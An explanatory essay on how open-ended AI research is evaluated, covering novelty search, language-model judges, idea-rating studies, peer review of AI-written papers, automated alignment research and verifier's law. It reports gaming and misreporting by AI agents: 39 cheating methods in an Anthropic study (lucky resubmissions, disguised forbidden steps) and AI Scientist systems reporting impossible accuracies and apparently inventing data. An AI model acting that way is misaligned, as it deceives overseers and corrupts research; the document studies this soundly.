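MAP-Elites still needs a quality score, and any error in that score affects the whole grid. If the score comes from a program that predicts binding, each cell will hold the molecule of its type with the highest *predicted* binding. A flaw in the program that inflates scores for molecules of many sizes could fill the grid with a hundred different false positives, and their variety might make them look more convincing.

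### Most new things are worthless

Lehman and Stanley also tested what happens when there are endless ways to be different. They removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for the distance score. A robot could always end up somewhere new by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls.

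Most open-ended problems resemble the maze without its outer walls, because a search can keep finding new solutions that are useless. The antibody loop from the laboratory example has about 200 trillion possible versions. Nearly all of them would be new, but few are likely to bind well to a given target. Similarly, a language model can write any number of research papers that differ from all earlier ones but are wrong.

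Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second condition to exclude meaningless novelty. They consider a system that produces a sequence of objects, such as aircraft designs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting object T after seeing the first t objects. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets both conditions:

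- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Some future object is always harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier objects always makes a later one easier to predict.

For example, an observer who has seen 10 aircraft designs might have an expected error of 5 for design 20 and 7 for design 35. Once the observer has seen 19 designs, the expected error for design 20 might fall to 2.

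A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to randomly chosen channels, each one may be a surprise, but the sequence isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next.

The result also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse that can't learn anything from the aircraft designs, an engineering student who can, and an alien who already knows it all. Only the student would find the system open-ended.

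This definition rules out noise but not false ideas. A novelist who keeps elaborating a fantasy world could meet both conditions, since readers who know the earlier books can better predict the later ones. The definition applies to a whole sequence, so it can't directly score a single molecule or hypothesis. Someone also has to choose what the observer should try to predict, and Hughes and colleagues say this choice determines what counts as interesting.

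### Language models as judges of interest

People often recognize an interesting problem without being able to define one. Woolley and Stanley used this ability in an early robot-maze experiment, where a person guided a novelty search by choosing interesting behaviours on a screen. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge what was interesting instead, reasoning that its training text contains a lot about what people find interesting or boring.

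In OMNI, the evaluator selects tasks for an AI agent to practise. One measure it uses is *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate. This favours tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible, but the agent can still practise small variations of a task indefinitely, such as laying out silverware in slightly different ways. OMNI therefore also gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks are interesting. The agent practises those the model judges uninteresting a thousandth as often as it otherwise would.

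The researchers compared this with learning progress alone and with tasks chosen at random. Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
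|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent with the language model even learned more of the boring tasks, which suggests that it learned skills from the interesting ones that it could use elsewhere. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 invented the tasks, while the other two methods used random combinations, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and then slicing bread. Part of the gain probably came from proposing tasks that were easier to learn.

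Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting, and the results in Crafter and BabyAI hardly changed. But in the main Crafter experiment, they defined a boring task as a repetition, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one. In two further versions, the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. The language model was good at spotting redundant tasks, which is much easier than judging whether a research question is worth years of work.

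*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the code for new tasks in a physics simulator. The system then compares each task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interesting by comparison. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks than either a version without the archive of earlier tasks or one without any judgment of interest. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts the new, interesting tasks the agent solves. However, a language model decides which tasks are interesting, so this measure can share the selection step's mistakes. Fifty people agreed with the system 72.7% of the time, but they were judging whether the agent had completed a task, not whether the task was interesting.

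Neither system trained its task generator to score well with the judge. Zhang and colleagues expect that such training would eventually make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting, and suggest updating the judge with human feedback. Other judge models have the same problem when a generator is trained against them.

### Can language models recognize a new idea?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether models can judge novelty in research, where the differences are subtler than in a game. The tests differ in their standards for what is new.

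In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built datasets in marketing and language processing from closed sets of related papers, using a language model to summarize the papers' main ideas. They also trained a small search model to find papers with similar ideas even if the wording differs, which helped the language model detect novelty better than the other methods they tried. A closed set makes the test manageable, but the test can only show that an idea is new compared with the papers in the set.

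*NovBench* (2026) instead relies on expert reviewers. It pairs each of 1,684 papers from a leading language-processing conference with what the reviewers wrote about its novelty. Models write their own assessments, which the benchmark grades for relevance, correctness, coverage and clarity. In its tests, current models showed a limited understanding of scientific novelty, and models fine-tuned for the task often failed to follow instructions.

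The most direct test of whether models can judge novelty is RINoBench, from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026). It has 1,381 research ideas, which people rated from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models get the idea, the rating criteria and the related work, so they don't have to search the literature. No model correctly identified any of the ideas that people had rated 1. Most of the models' ratings were 3 or 4, and they tended to find novelty even in ideas that had none.

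*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the test in August with models including Gemini 3 Pro, which did occasionally give a 1 or a 5. The ratings were still off by about one point on average. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on *macro-F1*, which measures how well a model identifies each of the five ratings, weighting all five equally. Random guessing would score about 20 if the ratings were equally common, and somewhat less otherwise.

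This weakness is hard to see in the models' explanations. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) notes that a model can give reasons much like a human expert's and still reach a very different verdict, so someone who reads only the explanations could easily trust the ratings too much.

These results measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong about novelty. Thomas Bloom's database listed Erdős problems as open although their solutions were already in print. An expert's rating of 5 may only mean that the expert hasn't seen the idea before. Establishing that an idea is new requires a literature search, and even a careful search can miss an obscure paper or one that uses different terms.

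### What to do with a novel candidate

A novelty measure can widen a search by keeping unusual candidates that a quality score would discard too early, but it can't show whether any of them is a solution. Even in the maze, Lehman and Stanley had to check separately whether a robot had reached the goal in order to decide when to stop the search. They had earlier suggested using novelty search to find rough solutions and a quality score to refine them.

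In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a well-known move that broke with convention and proved to be good. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Everyone could see that the move was unusual, but it could equally have been a blunder. AlphaGo went on to win the game, and Go players now study the move. For scientific ideas, *AI Finds A Way* recommends turning surprising AI outputs into hypotheses that experiments can test.

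## Judging research ideas and finished research

A research hypothesis can take minutes to read and months to test, so researchers have to choose which hypotheses to pursue before they know how any will turn out. Once they finish, other people have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the paper deserves publication. These are separate judgments. An idea that experts admire can fail when tested, and a paper can report careful experiments that don't answer its question.

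### Rating an idea before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether expert ratings of ideas hold up once somebody runs the experiments. In an earlier study, they had asked 79 reviewers to rate ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

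For the follow-up, the team gave 43 researchers one idea each. Human experts had written 19, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team assigned the ideas at random. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

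| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but these differences are not significant when each idea counts once. Some are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost the lead they had as written proposals, but it provides only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

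The first ratings also poorly predicted how individual ideas would be rated later, with only weak correlations in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting on paper even tended to get lower excitement ratings after the research was done.

One reason is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would go, and many assumed success. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The later reviewers could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

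The AI system was also worse at planning work that fits into three months. It often proposed large studies with native speakers or other experts, which reviewers found exciting. For six AI ideas and no human ideas, the participants replaced such a study with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the main result, so the replacements explain only a small part of the drop.

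*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI system also selected its candidates, by generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removing duplicates and ranking the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favoured features that also impress human reviewers on paper, it would have picked ideas whose first ratings were too high, just as the top score among many noisy ones is usually inflated. The follow-up did not test this explanation.

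Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may produce ideas that hold up better. Si and colleagues also point out that prompting methods are quick to test and may not represent other research. Checking 43 ideas their way took about 4,400 hours of expert work, which is too slow for thousands of candidates. They suggest training models on the outcomes of past experiments to predict which ideas will work.

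### Going back to the moment before the conclusion

Another way to avoid the wait is to start from finished investigations and hide their conclusions. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark built from 988 documents, including research papers, accident reports, and accounts of computer failures. A model gets the facts available before anyone had an explanation and has to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

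An accident report's author already knew the cause and chose what to mention accordingly, so deleting the last page would not be enough. One AI agent therefore rewrites the document. For an accident, it keeps times and measurements but removes verdicts and statements about causes. For a scientific paper, it builds the background from literature published before the discovery. It also extracts the document's own hypothesis, which stays hidden from the models under test. A second agent checks that the background doesn't reveal the hypothesis, that the original document supports the hypothesis, and that the background contains enough evidence to suggest it. If a check fails, the first agent tries again. Human experts examined 60 of the cases, and 92% passed all their criteria.

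Several hypotheses can be reasonable at this stage, so HypoArena has no answer key. A judge model compares two models' hypotheses in both orders, and a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula turns the verdicts into ratings. The ratings of fifteen language models spanned more than 360 points. When the judge instead scored each answer from 1 to 5, the models' average scores in each field differed by less than one point. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or higher, which leaves little room to distinguish a good hypothesis from a very good one.

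Zhong and colleagues also had experts judge 1,500 comparisons. The experts and the judge model ranked the competing models very similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.90. If there are no ties, this means they put about 95% of all pairs of models in the same order. In biomedicine, the correlation was only 0.53, or about 76% of pairs. These correlations measure agreement about which models do better on average, and averaging hides many individual mistakes. So even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that a laboratory could rely on the judge to choose between two hypotheses for one disease.

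The hidden hypotheses from the original documents also competed anonymously and came fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge considered how well the hypotheses fit the facts, how different they were from one another, and how useful they would be for further work, but not which of them later turned out to be true. The ranking therefore does not show that the three models understand the cases better than the original investigators. GPT-5.4 also prepared the cases, including the wording of the hidden hypotheses, so the benchmark may favour its style.

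### Evidence for a claim

After the experiments, a reviewer can ask what the results support. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) gives an example from data on reading. A table of reading times directly supports the claim that people with dyslexia read more slowly. The claim that reading in a foreign language makes the difficulty worse needs much more evidence, because the native and non-native readers may not have had comparable tasks. The paper's evaluation therefore scores each claim separately on how well the evidence supports it and how much the claim adds to our understanding. A claim has to do well on both, since a statement of the average reading time would be well supported but add little.

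*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how well claims are supported. It gave AI agents the data from 40 published studies in ten fields and a neutral research goal, but not the conclusions or the method of analysis. The agents had to decide what to claim. A judge model then checked each claim against 29 items on six dimensions and gave full, half or no credit for each item. Agents got credit only for tests they ran, not for tests they recommended.

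| Dimension | Maximum points | Share of points the four agents earned |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable evidence, from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in the data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and competing explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | under 1% |
| Novelty compared with earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability, a further test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

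The four agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenScience and DeepSeek Harness. Their total scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, too close to say any one was better. They could analyse data and document what they did, but they rarely tried to prove themselves wrong.

In one task, the data describe tiny delays before electrons escape when light hits them, and the curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect. The spikes could also come from interpolation, the calculation that fills the gaps between data points. An agent can check by repeating the analysis with another interpolation method. If it skips this control, it can keep a perfect record of how it obtained the spikes and still report a calculation error as a physical effect.

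Such a report can still score fairly well. Suppose an agent makes four different claims that each get full marks for traceable evidence and novelty but nothing for the other dimensions, which gives each claim 55 points. The best claim counts for 60% of the total and the next best for 20%, which gives 44 points, and the bonus for four acceptable claims adds 10. The agent scores 54 out of 100, not far below the actual results, without running any controls. A penalty applies to claims that the agent's own results clearly contradict, but a consistent error in the calculation would not trigger it.

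Careful controls would raise the score, but a claim with full marks could still be false, because the instrument that produced the data might have been faulty or the sample unusual. A true claim can also score badly if the agent gives little evidence for it. Yang and colleagues intend this, because they want to reward well-supported claims rather than lucky guesses. They say that a high score does not prove a real discovery, and that proof would need new data, new experiments and independent teams.

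The results also have narrower limits. All four agents ran on the same mid-range language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. This allows a fair comparison of the software around the model, but we can infer little about agents with stronger models. Each agent tried each task only once, and nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts. The novelty scores call for particular caution, because in other tests language models tended to rate work as novel when people did not. The result for independent data was near zero partly because some tasks in the benchmark came with only one dataset.

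### Six days on an unpublished question

A whole research project involves decisions that a fixed dataset leaves out, such as which experiments to run and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked researchers who had written that paper to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

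They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables encounters data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own use and more for computing.

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing.

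The agents had dropped their best ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no usable signal, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

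A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished document and a review form, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review. It found many of the flaws that the human reviewers found later. For example, it pointed out that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits in one paper, and that the failure of six measures in the other didn't rule out a better measure. But it listed these flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as roughly equally important. They answered serious criticism by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to design a better experiment or start again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

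An AI reviewer that recognizes bad research would be valuable even if the agent under review doesn't know how to improve. But these two cases can't show that the reviewer has this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The test would also need to include good papers. The reviewer's verdicts were also too mild, mostly "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected without hesitation.

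Kirgis and colleagues discuss several reasons for caution about their own results:

- The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.
- Two questions are a very small sample.
- The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.
- Other software around the model might have helped, although GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems when it worked on one of the questions in a different set-up.
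- Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

The team released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can disagree. In an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future evaluations. This would help with the team's bias, but reviewers' knowing they are grading an AI would still be a problem. A simple improvement would be to mix the AI's papers with papers by human researchers who had the same question and the same six days. The human papers would also show how much of the failure was due to the deadline.

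### AI papers in peer review

Reviewers at scientific conferences usually don't know who wrote a paper, and they have accepted several by AI systems. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports that the main programme of ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers that a system called Carl wrote with varying amounts of human help.

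These papers convinced some reviewers, but peer review at AI conferences is a noisy test. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, that rate of disagreement means each rejects half of what the other accepts.

A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 such papers is accepted is 88%. Sakana AI disclosed how many papers it had submitted, but an acceptance means much less if a company doesn't disclose this number. Even a company that does may have chosen its submissions from a much larger number of drafts.

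Reviewers may also miss problems that don't show up in the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 a dataset with errors they had added on purpose. If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, for example, even a perfect program will agree with only about 90% of them. The system sometimes reported an accuracy of 95% or 100%, which was impossible. Both this system and another, Agent Laboratory, also seem to have sometimes invented data and reported that it came from the original dataset. Shah therefore wants journals and conferences to inspect the code and the record of the AI's work as well as the paper, Undark reports.

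Automated reviewers are an obvious response to the growing number of submissions, and they can read code and logs that volunteer reviewers don't have time for. But they have a known bias when judging a paper's overall quality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews overemphasized technical validity and underemphasized novelty, compared with expert reviews. A correct but pointless paper could therefore be rated too highly. In the shadow evaluations, an agent could also get a recommendation to accept from one tool and to reject from another for the same kind of draft, so a developer who wants a favorable result can choose the most lenient tool.

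### Research with a measurable target

Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the experts rejected, did much better when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents using the model looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other language models. The agents reduced all ten kinds of behaviour they targeted, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and helping with harmful requests.

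For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results before they tried again. Each benchmark result was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

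share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third. The ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is 17%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark had not improved. An agent therefore couldn't get a high score by doing well on just one test.

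Chen and colleagues added several safeguards. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before it ran. The researchers also tested whether the improvement was general by using a benchmark the agents didn't know about, on which the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour. The improvements also carried over to larger models and, in almost all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The gains did not generalize when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, which is a good reason to use several.

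Even so, a review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

The agents also beat human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The team paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten kinds of behaviour. Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing a result. For each kind of behaviour, the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts and the best human method from about four ideas, so the agents' top score was much more likely to be inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and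 don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as a reason for people to choose the benchmarks, agents to find promising methods, and people to then refine those methods.

Measurable success was only one difference from the shadow evaluations. The agents could also test an idea in half an hour, so they had time to try many bad ones. They didn't have to decide what question an experiment should answer or whether the answer would interest anyone. Nobody graded their explanations of why a method worked, so an agent could score highly with a method it had misunderstood.

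A method that reduces a bad behaviour may not eliminate it. In two runs on agreeing with users' false beliefs, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The benchmarks are stand-ins for how a model behaves with real users, and the team didn't test whether the gains last if a model is later trained heavily on other tasks. The training may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured. A new or rare kind of bad behaviour may have no benchmark at all, and some problems may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which is far too long to test hundreds of methods.

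## Can reliable evaluators be built? The arguments

The agents at Anthropic succeeded partly because people had already built benchmarks that could grade their work. Many open-ended problems have no such check, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one. Jason Wei gives the best-known reason for optimism in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

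1. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this *verifier's law* and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.
2. People can make many tasks easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing test cases.
3. AI will therefore come to solve many tasks that are hard to verify today.

### Verifier's law as a prediction

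Wei's evidence for the first premise is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which leaves few of them for comparison.

The prediction is also difficult to refute. If AI fails at a task that is easy to verify, a defender can say that the task was impossible. A fairer test uses problems that people have already solved, and AlphaEvolve fell short on one, the Hardy–Littlewood constant. This failure is evidence against the idea that easy verification is enough for any given system to succeed, but not against a claim about what AI will eventually do. Wei is more specific about problems with all five of his properties, such as the hexagons, and expects AI to solve every solvable one in the next few years.

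The work described in the second premise can be enormous. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, is one of AI's great successes in science. In the interview *Michael Nielsen*, the physicist tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most of the credit belongs to the data. Laboratories had spent decades and several billion dollars measuring the roughly 180,000 protein structures that AlphaFold relied on.

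For an unsolved problem, some of this work is impossible. *Rethinking Verifiability* separates *privileged* information, such as an answer key, from *auxiliary* information, which a system can compute from the problem and the candidate alone. A second model's critique is auxiliary, so it can't add evidence that the problem and candidate don't already contain, but it can save the evaluator a lot of computing. Such a critique helps with a mathematical proof, because the proof contains everything needed to check it. It helps much less with a new molecule, because nobody knows how to calculate reliably from its formula whether it binds to its target.

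The same essay points out that parts of a problem are often easier to check than the whole, so an AI agent could write its own tests for the parts. Those tests would catch a wrong calculation in a paper but not a badly chosen question.

Verifier's law also applies to loopholes. A high score immediately confirms that a loophole works, so finding one is a task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. If people make a task easier to verify by switching to a poor proxy, they should expect AI to become good at exploiting the proxy.

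### Is checking easier than producing?

A related argument starts from the premise that checking a solution takes less ability than producing one. For example, people who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one. If the premise holds, a weak evaluator can supervise a strong generator, and people can recognize discoveries they couldn't have made.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of a model that can check solutions it cannot produce. Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, from invalid ones. The model did this almost perfectly on new networks, but it could not produce a single valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

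Whether this holds in general depends on how many correct answers a question has. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares a perfect producer with a perfect checker. If a question has exactly one correct answer, the producer can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with its own. The checker can produce an answer only by testing possible answers one after another, which may take impractically long. Producing is then harder than checking, provided that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

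With many correct answers, the order can reverse. If someone guesses at random until the checker accepts, then:

average number of guesses = possible answers ÷ correct answers

If only one of a million possible answers is correct, finding it by random guessing takes a million guesses on average, but if half of them are correct, it takes only two. The paper compares the set of correct answers to a dartboard, which is easier to hit if it is bigger, although its exact edge may still be hard to describe.

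The paper's formal example is producing two networks with different structures. Anyone can do this by giving one network more connections than the other. Deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure can be much harder. The paper calls this NP-hard. Nobody has proved that, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every pair. However, a problem can have many correct answers and still be easy to check. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit shows whether a number is odd.

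Open-ended problems often have many acceptable answers, so the result for single answers doesn't cover them. A common response is to make the generator supply evidence with its answer. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is an easy way to make a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who sees only the result, 8,633, has to search for the factors, and with numbers hundreds of digits long the search can become hopeless. If the generator also supplies the two factors, the check takes one multiplication and two quick tests of whether they are prime. An evaluator can apply this rule to everything, as proof assistants do, by rejecting any candidate whose justification it can't follow. But it then also rejects good candidates that nobody can justify yet, such as a correct theory before its decisive experiment.

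An evaluator can reject a candidate solution after confirming one flaw, but accepting it requires some assurance that there are none. For example, a programmer can usually confirm a security hole that somebody points out, but confirming that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack.

Experiments also don't show that language models are generally better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and another that documents cases where models seem better at producing. The first result is unsurprising because recalling a fact and recognizing it depend on much the same knowledge. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), checking helps AI systems most when it adds outside evidence, tools or formal checks. A model that rereads its own answer without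 these may fail to improve it or even make it worse. The evidence therefore supports particular checks, such as the one for Hamiltonian cycles, more than the general rule that checking is easier than producing.

### Recognizing good work without an answer key

Scientists had no answer key for the theory of relativity, yet most came to accept it. If a community can recognize good work without an answer key, a usable evaluator must exist, and developers might be able to build something like it.

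In the interview, Patel concludes from the history of special relativity that science has some process for telling theories apart before a decisive test. Hendrik Lorentz found the theory's central equations before Einstein, but he explained them as effects of moving through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists adopted Einstein's interpretation well before experiments around 1940 showed that muons, short-lived particles created by cosmic rays, decay more slowly when they move fast. Nielsen thinks those results would have been a massive setback for Lorentz's view.

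Nielsen objects to the word "process" because it suggests a procedure set in advance. Outstanding physicists such as Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Michelson never fully accepted special relativity, and no central authority or standard method settled the matter. He also argues that science gets stuck where the old methods fail, because researchers have already applied those methods everywhere else. An evaluator that encodes what worked in the past would then be least reliable on the problems where it is most needed.

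The community's success shows that recognition is possible, but it took many people arguing and running new experiments for decades. A judge model trained on experts' current verdicts copies those opinions and leaves out whatever later changes the experts' minds. Individual verdicts are also a poor substitute for the long-run result. The two NeurIPS committees, for example, disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

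### Progress below the threshold

Another argument for optimism is that people may overlook progress on tasks that are hard to verify. In the experiment that gave 12 models the same research to reproduce, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so pass-or-fail grading would have shown years of failure and then sudden success. Scoring the attempts against a list of 14 requirements showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. If research ideas are improving in the same way, a scientist who rejects all of them as not good enough will not notice. A check that is useless today may also start to work once the candidates are good enough for it to tell better ones from worse.

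The experimenter could write those 14 requirements because the original study was published in 2018. Nobody can write the equivalent list for an unsolved problem, and a guess at how to give partial credit may reward the wrong thing, as it did for the robot in the dead end near its goal. Better candidates can also be harder to judge. Some of the later attempts looked mostly right but lacked a minus sign, which turned a contest between two players into cooperation. A grader who didn't know where to look could easily have passed them. So we can't expect a reliable check just because the attempts get better.

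### Copernicus and the evaluator of 1543

Patel's main argument is pessimistic. He thinks people expect too much of AI in science because they assume that experiments will grade theories as quickly as tests grade code. His historical case against this goes as follows:

1. An evaluator fitted to existing data prefers the theory that describes those data most accurately and simply.
2. In 1543, when Copernicus published his Sun-centred system, that theory was Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. It gave more accurate predictions, and it also needed fewer epicycles, the small extra circles that both systems used to match the planets' movements.
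3. Copernicus was nevertheless closer to the truth.
4. The evaluator would therefore have rejected the better theory.

The most obvious test would also have given the wrong answer. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called *stellar parallax*. The ancient Greeks saw no shift and dismissed the Sun-centred system that Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC. The stars were too far away for the Greeks to see the shift, which astronomers did not measure until 1838.

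Patel's argument works against an evaluator that scores theories by their current accuracy. If a theory's true value is how much it will explain in the future, current accuracy can be a bad proxy for it. But to show that no good evaluator is possible, Patel would need the stronger premise that nothing else available before 1838 favoured Copernicus. He doesn't claim this, and it isn't true.

Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In the Sun-centred system, this happens because the Earth overtakes them or they overtake it, while Ptolemy had to build it in separately. In 1610, Galileo saw that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not explain. Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth, could explain them. But in 1687, Newton explained the planets' orbits, falling objects and the tides with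 a single law of gravity. Nielsen considers that unification part of the reason the Sun-centred theory became compelling. Astronomers therefore had strong evidence for it 144 years after Copernicus, and about a century and a half before anyone measured parallax.

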